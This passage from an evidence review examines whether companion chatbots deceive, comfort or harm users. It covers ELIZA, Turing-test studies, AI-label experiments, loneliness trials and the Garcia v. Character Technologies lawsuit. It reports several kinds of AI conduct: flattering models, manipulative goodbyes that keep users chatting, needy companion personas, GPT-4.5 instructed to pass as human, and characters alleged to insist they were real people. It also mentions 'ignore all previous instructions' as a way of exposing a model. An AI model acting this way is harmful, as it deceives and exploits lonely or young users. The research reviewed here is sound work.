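Many users, however, refused to believe that Zo was a program and insisted that an army of people was typing the replies. Weizenbaum had reported the same mistake in 1966, and Zo's makers did not hide that it was a machine. Holohan and Müller are right that people can become attached to a machine without mistaking it for a person, but the mistake was evidently common enough for Zo's developers to remark on it. We cannot tell from the study how common it was, and analysts inferred the study's list of motives from the logs without asking users.

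A good reason for talking to a machine can also go out of date. Slack's patients valued a listener that would not judge them, and his hospital interviews were confidential. A person who tells a commercial chatbot about a drinking problem is spared the same embarrassment, but the conversation goes to a company's computers. Users' reasons are therefore much better evidence that they are not deluded than that no one is exploiting them. Their reasons for starting also cannot show whether the habit makes them more or less lonely in the long run.

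### An old alarm

Slack also thought that earlier inventions had met the same hostility as his programs. He wrote that every invention that let people communicate without meeting had drawn early criticism from humanists who found it depersonalizing and from traditionalists who disliked novelty. He imagined a sceptic watching the first Sumerian carve writing in stone and predicting that people would soon stop talking to each other. Plato objected to theatre. The American Medical Association at first criticized Benjamin Spock's 1946 guide to baby care for pandering to the public, but such guides later became commonplace.

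The list is entertaining but does not prove much. The Sumerian is made up, and theatre was not new when Plato attacked it. A list of past warnings that leaves out the ones that came true will also make any new warning look false.

The psychologist Amy Orben offered a more careful account in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). One of her examples is a paediatrician, Mary Preston, who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

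1. A new technology spreads, and people connect it with worries they already have about the young or about society.
2. Politicians take up the worry and pass it to scientists, who are supposed to supply an answer.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have little theory that carries over from the previous technology.
4. Their evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy, and by then the public is worried about something newer.

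Research on talking machines closely fits the third stage of Orben's cycle. Selmi's team compared a program with a waiting list in 1990, and the Therabot team made the same comparison 35 years later. The study Weizenbaum planned, which would vary a program's quality and ask users what they believed about it, would still be useful. Orben explains why alarms recur and why research on them makes so little progress, but she does not show that the alarms are false. A society stuck in her cycle would be slow to recognize a true alarm.

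The media scholar Simone Natale questions another part of the critics' case. In *Deceitful Media* (2021), he distinguishes outright fraud from "banal deception", the small, everyday illusions that make a machine easier to use. A person who says "thank you" to a voice assistant is going along with an illusion because it is convenient, as a filmgoer does, without mistaking the machine for a human being. This describes most users better than Sparrow's theory of subconscious false belief. But Natale only partly supports the defenders. He thinks banal deception deserves more scrutiny because people hardly notice it, and that it gives influence to whoever designs it.

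Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, accuses critics of helping companies advertise their products. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and presents them as dangers. For example, a firm boasts that its software can control what people do, a critic agrees and calls it a catastrophe, and neither checks whether the software works. The charge applies to some of the warnings in this history. Scheutz feared for whole societies at a time when robots could barely hold a conversation, and Weizenbaum based his claims of delusion on a few anecdotes.

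Vinsel's objection fails against other critics. Weizenbaum's main complaint about ELIZA was that people overrated it, and he published its workings so that they would stop. The Sparrows doubted that robots would be able to wash or lift anyone. De Freitas and colleagues measured the delays caused by manipulative goodbyes and reported that they were short. The objection is a good reason to ask critics for measurements, which some have supplied.

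### How far a chatbot resembles a radio

Talking machines resemble broadcasting in some ways. Both came into the home, filled hours people might have spent with others, and worried adults, most of all about children. Radio and television also produced one-sided attachments. In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how hosts addressed the audience as if chatting with a friend, and how viewers came to feel they knew the hosts. Horton and Wohl called this para-social interaction. Most people who felt that way about a television host presumably came to no harm, and it would be rash to assume that every attachment to a chatbot is worse.

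But a television host could not hear the viewer, while a chatbot answers what a particular person has just said and may remember what they said last month. It can agree when someone writes that their friends are all against them, and it can ask them to stay when they try to leave. The reassuring history of radio includes no test of a machine that can adjust to one listener's weaknesses, because no broadcaster could do that.

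Broadcasts were also public, so parents, critics and regulators could hear the same crime drama as the child and argue about it. Chatbot conversations are private, and usually only the user and the company have a record of them. If something goes wrong, outsiders may find out late, so the absence of visible harm is weaker evidence of safety than it was for radio.

Television might take an evening that someone would have spent with a friend, but nobody mistook it for therapy or asked it whether to leave a husband. People do ask chatbots such things, and this difference is the hardest for the two groups of defenders to reconcile with both of their arguments. Colby's successors value the machine because it can do some of a therapist's work by changing how a troubled person thinks. If it can do that, it can presumably also change their thinking for the worse, so the comparison with radio offers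 little reassurance. A defender who holds both positions has to say that the effects are modest in either direction. The pooled trials are consistent with that for the average patient, but they provide little evidence about the few who might be badly hurt.

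## Does knowing that it is a machine protect people?

Critics and defenders both appeal to what users know. Sparrow thought that people who love a robot must be mistaken about it, while Holohan and Müller reply that most users of companion chatbots know they are talking to a machine. Most proposed safeguards assume that the harm comes from a mistaken belief about the machine, and that telling people the truth removes the harm. There is good evidence that people mistake machines for human beings when nobody has told them otherwise, but much less that they stop responding to a machine as if it were a person once they know what it is.

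### Taking a machine for a person

The best-known early case of mistaken identity comes from Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive, a vice president came to the computer room one Saturday morning, hoping to use the machine for a demonstration. A note on the teletype told people to type all their messages there and end them with a period. A version of ELIZA was running, and he mistook it for Daniel Bobrow, a colleague who later told the story. Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, found such stories hard to believe because they rely heavily on coincidence. The note makes this one more believable, since it gave anyone who came in a reason to start typing. But Pruijt is right that reports of ELIZA's effect on its users are anecdotes.

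In the late 1960s, Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA more systematically to study the human side of a conversation. They ran Weizenbaum's program with a slightly different script, called YapYap. In a sample that Berry and Ciston reprint, a subject types that they have been very depressed, and the program asks to hear more about these feelings. The subject answers that the feelings usually start on going to work, and the program asks for a little more detail.

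The hospital group was not explicitly studying what people took the program to be, but in a passage that Shrager quotes, they wrote that its plausible replies often led to "dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer", which they considered a distraction. Printouts of their subjects' conversations later turned up in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, a website by researchers who study the program, describes them as the only known examples of real people talking to the original ELIZA, apart from the tidied-up conversation that Weizenbaum published. The printouts don't show what the subjects thought was answering them.

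Kenneth Colby tested PARRY, his imitation of a paranoid patient, on psychiatrists. Wilks and Catizone report in *Human-Computer Conversation* that the psychiatrists could not tell its remarks from those of real patients in a blind comparison, though PARRY's mistakes could be excused as part of the role.

The best modern evidence comes from Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists in San Diego. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used the three-party format that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each participant messaged a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. In their earlier tests, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), participants talked to only one partner and judged whether it was human. The table shows how often participants judged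 each kind of partner to be human.

| Test | Partners | Best language model | ELIZA | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 22% | 66% |
| 2024 | One | 54% (GPT-4) | 22% | 67% |
| 2025 | Two at once | 73% (GPT-4.5) | 23% | 27% against GPT-4.5, 77% against ELIZA |

In 2025, participants were considerably more likely to pick GPT-4.5 as the human than the real person beside it. The result held among both undergraduates and paid online participants, over 1,023 games, but it depended heavily on the model's instructions. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when the researchers told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and 36% when they told it only to convince people that it was human. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions therefore has a large influence on whether people mistake it for a person.

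Participants chose ELIZA as the human in 23% of games. Random guessing would have produced 50%, so the figure does not mean that almost a quarter of people found ELIZA convincing. Participants would choose it in 23% of games if they recognized it in 54% and guessed at random in the rest. Still, *When ELIZA meets therapists* recalls Turing's prediction that by 2000 most interrogators would guess correctly only 70% of the time. People in 2025 guessed correctly 77% of the time against a program from the 1960s, which is close to his prediction. One participant chose ELIZA with 87% confidence because the human partner had been so hostile.

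Teaching people about language models seems a poor substitute for telling them when they are talking to one. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them, but in 2025 neither such knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots consistently helped. Most participants made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. Those who said something bizarre, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, did better, but few people would do either when getting to know a new friend.

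These participants also knew that one of their two partners was a machine. The target of a swindle gets no such warning, so the tests may understate how easily an undisclosed chatbot could fool someone in ordinary life. The tests are less relevant to companion apps, whose users have usually chosen to talk to a chatbot. Even so, some users of Microsoft's Zo insisted that people were typing its replies.

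### Treating a machine as a person

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply social rules to computers without thinking that computers are people. In one of their experiments, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on a different one. Those who used the same computer rated it more highly, much as people are kinder about someone's work when that person asks. Participants denied that they would ever be polite to a machine.

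Nass and Youngme Moon attributed such results to social habits in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000). A computer uses words, responds to what people do, and fills a role such as teacher. People associate these few traits with human beings, so they respond with habits learned from dealing with other people, including politeness and returning favours. They then stop attending to other information, such as the obvious fact that they are using a machine. Nass and Moon called this "mindlessness", a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. They rejected the idea that participants secretly thought the computer was human, because experienced users behaved this way too and said that treating a computer as a person would be inappropriate.

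The flattery experiment by Fogg and Nass fits this account, since people liked the computer more for praise that they knew had nothing to do with their work. But the habits may weaken with familiarity. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and found that participants no longer showed special politeness to the computer they had worked with. This weakens the claim that any machine with a few social signs will set off these habits. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which have many more of these signs than a desktop computer did in the 1990s.

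Garfinkel argued instead that users actively make sense of a machine's replies. In the late 1950s he had people ask a "counselor" yes-or-no questions about serious personal problems. The answers were random, but the participants, who did not know this, made sense of them and often felt they could see at a glance what the counselor had in mind. In discussions with the hospital group in 1968, Garfinkel argued that ELIZA supplied only half of each exchange and its users supplied the rest. On this view the users were not deluded, contrary to what Weizenbaum thought, because understanding another person takes the same effort.

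Garfinkel's counselor experiment shows how little a partner needs to contribute, but it does not show what people do when they know a machine is answering, because his participants believed they had a human adviser. Garfinkel and Nass disagree about how attentive users are, but on either account a user can treat a program as a partner without being mistaken about what it is.

Pruijt collects four explanations that writers have given for the ELIZA effect: ignorance of the technology, an increasingly mechanical view of the world, a general ability to suspend disbelief, and a tendency to see human qualities in things. Of these, explaining how a program works would directly remove only ignorance.

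### Changing only the label

In 1966, Weizenbaum and Garfinkel each proposed experiments that would vary whether users believed they were dealing with a human or a machine. Psychologists have since run similar experiments, mostly with written messages rather than long relationships.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this*, separated the effect of a message's words from the effect of its supposed author. Participants received a reply from a person or an AI system and were told which had written it, though according to Labroots (2024) they were sometimes told wrongly. The AI system's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, whether or not it did.

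This result gives Sparrow some support, because part of the comfort evidently came from believing that a person had responded. But some of the comfort may not depend on that belief, since Slack found that people became calmer after talking to a computer they knew did not understand them. Wakslak also cautioned that the effects might change, which could well happen as people get used to receiving sympathy from machines.

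People who prefer a human response can also act on that preference only if they are told which responses come from a machine. *The AI empathy paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, reports four studies in which Joshua Wenger and colleagues offered participants a choice between an empathetic response from a human and one from ChatGPT. Participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, although people rated the AI responses as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. The preference for a human is real but modest. Someone who prefers a human for reasons other than the quality of the reply is not making a mistake. Richard, the disabled man who told Turkle he would rather have a cruel carer with "a story" than a kind robot, had such a reason.

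Labeling a message as AI-generated does not necessarily make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Some labels attributed the message to AI and others to a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were. On average, the messages shifted views by almost 10 percentage points.

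This isn't necessarily a failure of judgment. A sound argument for paying athletes is just as sound if a machine wrote it, so a reader who rejected it because of the label would be making a mistake. The result is worrying only when the message is false or manipulative, because the label doesn't protect people from it. The experiment also used impersonal arguments, so it doesn't show whether a label would reduce the influence of a companion that someone has confided in for months.

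Together, the experiments suggest that telling people they are dealing with a machine may take away some of the comfort but leave most of the influence, which would be a problem for anyone relying on labels. However, the experiments measured comfort and influence with different messages and different people, so a single experiment that measured both would be much more convincing.

### What follows for a disclosure rule

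The Turing tests support the deception critics on one point, because people can no longer reliably detect a machine instructed to pass as human and so need to be told. People also feel less heard when a message is labelled as AI, which supports the critics' claim that comfort can depend on a false belief.

Most of the other evidence supports the defenders, who deny that users must be deluded. People can be polite to a computer, enjoy its flattery and find its words persuasive while knowing that it is a machine. The secretary who asked Weizenbaum to leave the room also knew she was using a program. Sparrow can still say that such people subconsciously believe otherwise, but Nass and Moon explain their behaviour without assuming a false belief.

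Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not make users safe. A person can understand exactly what it is and still stay up until three in the morning because it produced a message asking them not to go.

The case for a disclosure rule is therefore strong as a way to prevent impersonation and let people choose. The rule is a small burden, and even people who think chatbots are good company have no obvious reason to want users fooled about what they are. The case for a label as protection against dependence or bad advice is much weaker. Users who know they are talking to an AI may still not know whether its advice is sound, whether the company earns more when they stay, or whether the model agrees with everyone. Weizenbaum saw part of this problem in 1967, when he wanted programs to reveal what they had failed to understand. A chatbot would help its user more by pointing out that it had heard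 only one side of a quarrel than by repeating that it was software.

Repeated reminders, which some laws now require, might do more than a single notice. Nass and Moon attribute the habit of treating computers socially to inattention, so reminding people of the facts could stop it. But reminders may not be enough, since the participants in their experiments were polite to a computer that was in front of them the whole time.

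### A trial of reminders

A good test would randomly assign people who are about to start using a companion chatbot to one of three groups for six months. Everyone would learn at the start that the companion is a machine. The first group would get no further reminders. The second would see regular reminders during conversations, and the third would see equally frequent messages on a neutral subject, such as the time. The third group is necessary because any message interrupts a conversation, and an interruption alone might prompt someone to stop chatting.

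The researchers would ask participants what they believed about the chatbot and also measure their behavior. They could record hours of use and contact with friends, and measure loneliness before, during and after the trial. Halfway through, they could ask everyone to stop for a week and see who managed it, which would test for dependence better than asking them whether they felt attached. They could also have the chatbot give harmless but plainly bad advice, such as a slow route across town, and count how many people followed it.

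If harm comes from a mistake about what the machine is, the reminders should first correct people's beliefs and then improve their lives compared with the neutral messages. If it comes from inattention, beliefs should hardly differ between the groups, but people should behave differently after a reminder, perhaps only for a few minutes. If users know what they are doing and want the company, the reminders should change little except how much they enjoy it. Some might feel worse, since a lonely person who has just confided something painful may not want to be told that nobody is there.

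A trial of reminders would need about 400 people in each group at the end to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the benefit for depression in the pooled chatbot trials. Any large chatbot company could afford this, since it already has the users and the records. The trial would not settle whether reminders prevent rare disasters, because a harm that befalls one user in 1,000 would probably not occur at all in a group of 400.

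## Does attachment leave people lonelier or more dependent?

Turkle feared that people who get used to simulated affection will come to want less from one another, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks AI friends can provide companionship for people who feel more alone than they would like, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. Randomized trials so far give little support to either view. Over two to six weeks, chatbots changed ordinary users' loneliness only slightly, and the direction varied between trials. Friendly chatbots make people more attached to them, but there is much less evidence that typical users become dependent. These trials are too small to detect rare disasters such as suicides, which need other kinds of evidence.

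### Two weeks without AI

Taking chatbots away from randomly chosen users is the most direct way to learn how chatbots affect them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

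The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The two-week group also met people in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

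Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the ban, some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked the AI. As the Sparrows had noted about cleaners, people who provide practical help often provide company too. If this explains the result, a chatbot can reduce human contact even when people use it for practical tasks rather than companionship.

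The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The team had designed the trial to detect an effect three times as large, and this one only just reached statistical significance. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and many may have expected the longer break to do them good. About 86% of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, though correcting for dropouts gave similar results. People who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, which is odd if AI had been taking up time they would have spent with others. However, people who had held accounts for longer did benefit more.

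### Friendlier and more flattering chatbots

Other trials gave people a chatbot and varied how it behaved or what they discussed with it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They assigned participants to type or speak, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. In the October 2025 revision of the paper, none of these assignments had a significant effect.

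People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But nobody had assigned them to the extra use, so this part of the trial has the same weakness as a survey. Lonely people may have had more reason to keep talking to it.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) uses the same trial to argue that routine conversations lead people to prefer AI for emotional support, even when the chatbot isn't designed as a companion. This is plausible, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much preferences would have changed anyway, or how much they changed because researchers told people to talk to ChatGPT every day.

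Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a language model acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. At one extreme the model was cold and formal, and at the other it expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and participants had short conversations with the model every weekday for four weeks.

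The friendlier settings produced more attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, people with a relationship-seeking model were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with a relationship-avoiding one, and 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. People also rated the friendlier models as more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

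The estimated difference in emotional health between people who used the friendlier models and people who used the colder ones was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, a score that combined loneliness with social connection, the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow intervals are good evidence that a month with a friendly chatbot has about the same effect on the average person's emotional and social health as a month with a cold one. They are weaker evidence about chatbots in general, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between this study and their other one, in which 1,506 people used the AI only once.

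The paper's most alarming figure is that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the paper treats as a sign that dependency was forming. By itself, this is weak evidence of dependency, because about a quarter of participants would have shown the same pattern if each person's wanting and liking had drifted up or down at random.

The comparison between models is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking model also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics, one more person showed it for every 11 users. But "wanting" meant sadness when conversations ended, which is a sign of attachment but well short of dependence in the strict sense.

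People became most attached to the model at a moderately friendly setting, because the most effusive version put them off. The typical leading model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unmodified model to that setting. A company that tunes its chatbot to please people in a first conversation could therefore end up with the version people get most attached to, without intending it.

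Flattering chatbots seem to affect how people feel about their interactions with one another. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The flattered group spent just as much time with other people but reported less satisfaction with those interactions than the neutral group did, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

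Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop to users comparing the chatbot with the people in their lives. The flattered group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by those people, so those people stood out less. Turkle's graduate student who would have swapped her boyfriend for a robot was making the same comparison. However, satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the trial compared flattered users with users of a neutral chatbot. It does not show that flattered users were less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot.

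### Relief that does not add up

Defenders can point to several experiments in which AI companions clearly help, including some of De Freitas's own, which he reviews in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). People felt less lonely right after talking to a companion, mainly because they felt heard. Talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. Over a week of daily conversations, people felt relief each day, but the effect did not build up.

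The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting an unfamiliar student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did improve students' moods more than the journal did, so a researcher who asked them how they felt just after a chat would have concluded that it worked.

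Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suggests that students with a human partner benefited from being able to give support as well as receive it. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The point about meeting beforehand is a fair criticism of the comparison. But a fellow student can also become a friend or introduce someone to other people, which is a real advantage of human company.

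Colby's defence was that the alternative to a machine is often nobody, so the journal is the more relevant comparison. Sam did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, though with about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. In a more encouraging six-week study that De Freitas describes, students who received a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. This comparison has the same weakness as the Therabot trial's, but the result suggests that a companion designed to improve people's lives might do better than one designed to be pleasant.

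A chatbot can also help people talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who used AI to prepare for it were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated.

### Why surveys of lonely users mislead

Surveys usually make AI companions look worse than trials do. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), by Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. People who used it mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than those who used it mainly for other things. People with fewer friends and relatives were also more likely to use it for companionship.

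The chatbot may have made these users unhappy, or they may have started using it because they were already unhappy. A bereavement or the loss of a job might also have caused both the unhappiness and the chatbot use. A survey taken at one moment would show the same results in each case.

The size of the problem is easy to underestimate. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 are lonely, and companion chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Of the lonely adults, 30% use one, compared with 10% of the others.

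| | Use a companion | Do not use one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Share who are lonely | 43% | 16% | 20% |

A survey of this town would find that users are more than two and a half times as likely to be lonely as non-users. Suppose the chatbots then help 15 of the 60 lonely users stop being lonely. The share of lonely people among users falls to 32%, which is still twice the figure for non-users, so a survey would make the chatbots look harmful even though they had helped.

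Following people over time shows which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated at a later survey. Isolated people also tended to increase their use later. Both effects were small. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse.

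Folk warned 404 Media against calling this a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could be causing both the chatbot use and the loneliness. For example, someone might turn to a chatbot in March because of a divorce, and be lonelier by July for the same reason. The study makes it somewhat more likely that social use of chatbots increases loneliness, but it cannot rule out these other causes.

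*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who were still using chatbots intensively at the end spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Companions may displace friends, but the team measured all three at the same follow-up survey, so people with lower well-being could instead have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and those who left may have fared differently.

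Company records show how people use a chatbot but not how their lives are going. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. In 2025, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT analysed millions of conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An average over all users can therefore look reassuring even if a minority are heavily attached.

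These trials recruited adults, but teenagers also use companions a great deal. De Freitas reports a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an organization that studies children's media use. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion, 13% used one daily, and a third had chosen an AI over a person for a conversation about something important or serious. The last figure is the survey's closest measure of whether AI is replacing people, but some of those teenagers may have had nobody suitable to talk to, or a question they would never have asked anyone they knew.

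### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

In early 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. De Freitas and colleagues compared users' Reddit posts before and after each change. After each change, users expressed more sadness and longing for the old version, and Replika users reacted more strongly. People who had described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to express poor mental health. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

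*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) cites research by Jaime Banks on the closure of the companion app Soulmate. Most of the users she studied described the closure as a death and tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

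These reactions are strong evidence of attachment but much weaker evidence of dependence. People also mourn their dogs, and we do not usually conclude that the dogs were bad for them. Someone who rebuilds a lost companion elsewhere may have been unable to give it up, or may only have enjoyed it and seen no reason to stop. People who post on Reddit about a loss are also unlikely to be typical users.

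A withdrawal is an accidental version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but with people who had much more to lose. Posts written in the first days of grief cannot show whether former Replika or Soulmate users saw more of their friends six months later, which would be very useful to know.

The withdrawals do show that a company can change a companion's character overnight without giving users a say. This is a risk whether or not companions are good for people, and users stand to lose more if the companion had been good for them.

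Caring for the companion may also make it harder to leave. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that expressed needs and left them feeling responsible. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Turkle had noticed the same thing with Furbies. De Freitas predicts that this sense of duty, more than the comfort people receive, will explain why some of them withdraw from other people. This prediction can be tested, and it is worrying if it is right, because a company can easily write a needy character.

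Most ordinary users, by contrast, seem able to stop. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey had avoided AI assistants throughout, and two weeks later the group still reported using AI less than the others. But everyone in the trial had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer the most dependent users would probably have refused.

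### For whom is it worse?

The Character.AI survey behind Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) supports a weaker claim than that headline. People with small social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and companionship use was associated with lower well-being. But the 2025 version of the study found no evidence that companionship use altered the link between a small network and low well-being. The three-week flattery trial also found that its main effects were no greater in people with weaker social ties.

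A better-supported guess is that people who use companions intensively and confide in them a lot are at risk. In the Character.AI survey, the link between companionship and low well-being was strongest among these users. Self-selection could also explain this, since people in serious trouble have more to confide. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the texting trial and the year-long survey, told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

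In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed little between the groups. Perhaps a companion satisfies the wish for closeness without changing how isolated someone's life is. Those with the closest bonds did not need to believe that the AI had a mind, which is further evidence against Sparrow's view that such comfort rests on a false belief.

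The trials give Turkle's prediction a little support. Users flattered by an AI thought slightly less of their human company, and people without AI saw slightly more of one another. But she was writing about several generations, and three weeks is too short to test that well. Her prediction that authenticity will lose its value has not come true so far. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people said they valued emotional support far more from friends and family than from an AI.

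The defenders are right that companions comfort people in the moment, but there is little evidence beyond six weeks that companions make lonely people less lonely. The defenders' strongest argument concerns people who have nobody else, yet the trials have mostly recruited students and people who take online surveys, many of whom have other people in their lives.

### What would settle it

If the true effect on loneliness is about 0.10 standard deviations, a trial needs roughly 1,600 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a third drop out, it would have to start with about 2,400 in each. It should last at least a year, because the pleasure of a new companion fades within weeks and friendships form and lapse over months. The researchers would also need to recruit enough isolated people to analyse them separately, or the results would again apply only to people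 who already have company.

One group would receive a companion and another would not. A third could text a fellow participant every day, which is cheap and has already worked for students. Diaries would show whether the companion reduced the time participants spent with other people. Dependence could be tested as in the trial of reminders, but with a month's break at the end instead of a week's.

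The hardest part may be finding people for the group without a companion, because fewer adults each year have never used a chatbot. Researchers can instead pay existing users to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did. But recruiting the people who would miss their companions most would take far more than $40 a week, and some would refuse any amount.

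## Deaths, delusions and the court record

Suicide and psychosis are too rare for ordinary clinical trials to measure, so evidence about whether chatbots contribute to them comes mainly from lawsuits, clinics and company records. The lawsuits contain the most detailed accounts, but most of the details are allegations. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Adam Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a guide to the court dockets.

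### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's two founders, Google, and Google's parent company. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida described her allegations in its 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

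Garcia alleged that Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. She said he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone and left the school basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one character he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist who did not know about the app thought social media was causing his troubles. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with the character shortly before he died.

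If this account is accurate, Sewell's attachment was dependence even in the strict sense, because he could not cut back and the habit had displaced other parts of his life. The account would still not establish whether the dependence caused his death or a growing illness caused both.

The complaint combines all three kinds of warning. Garcia alleged misjudgment, saying that many characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell was too young to know better. She alleged injury, and she alleged exploitation, saying that the company used his data to hold his attention and collect more data. She also alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders in 2021, and that its employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning to the text", the same worry Weizenbaum had in 1966.

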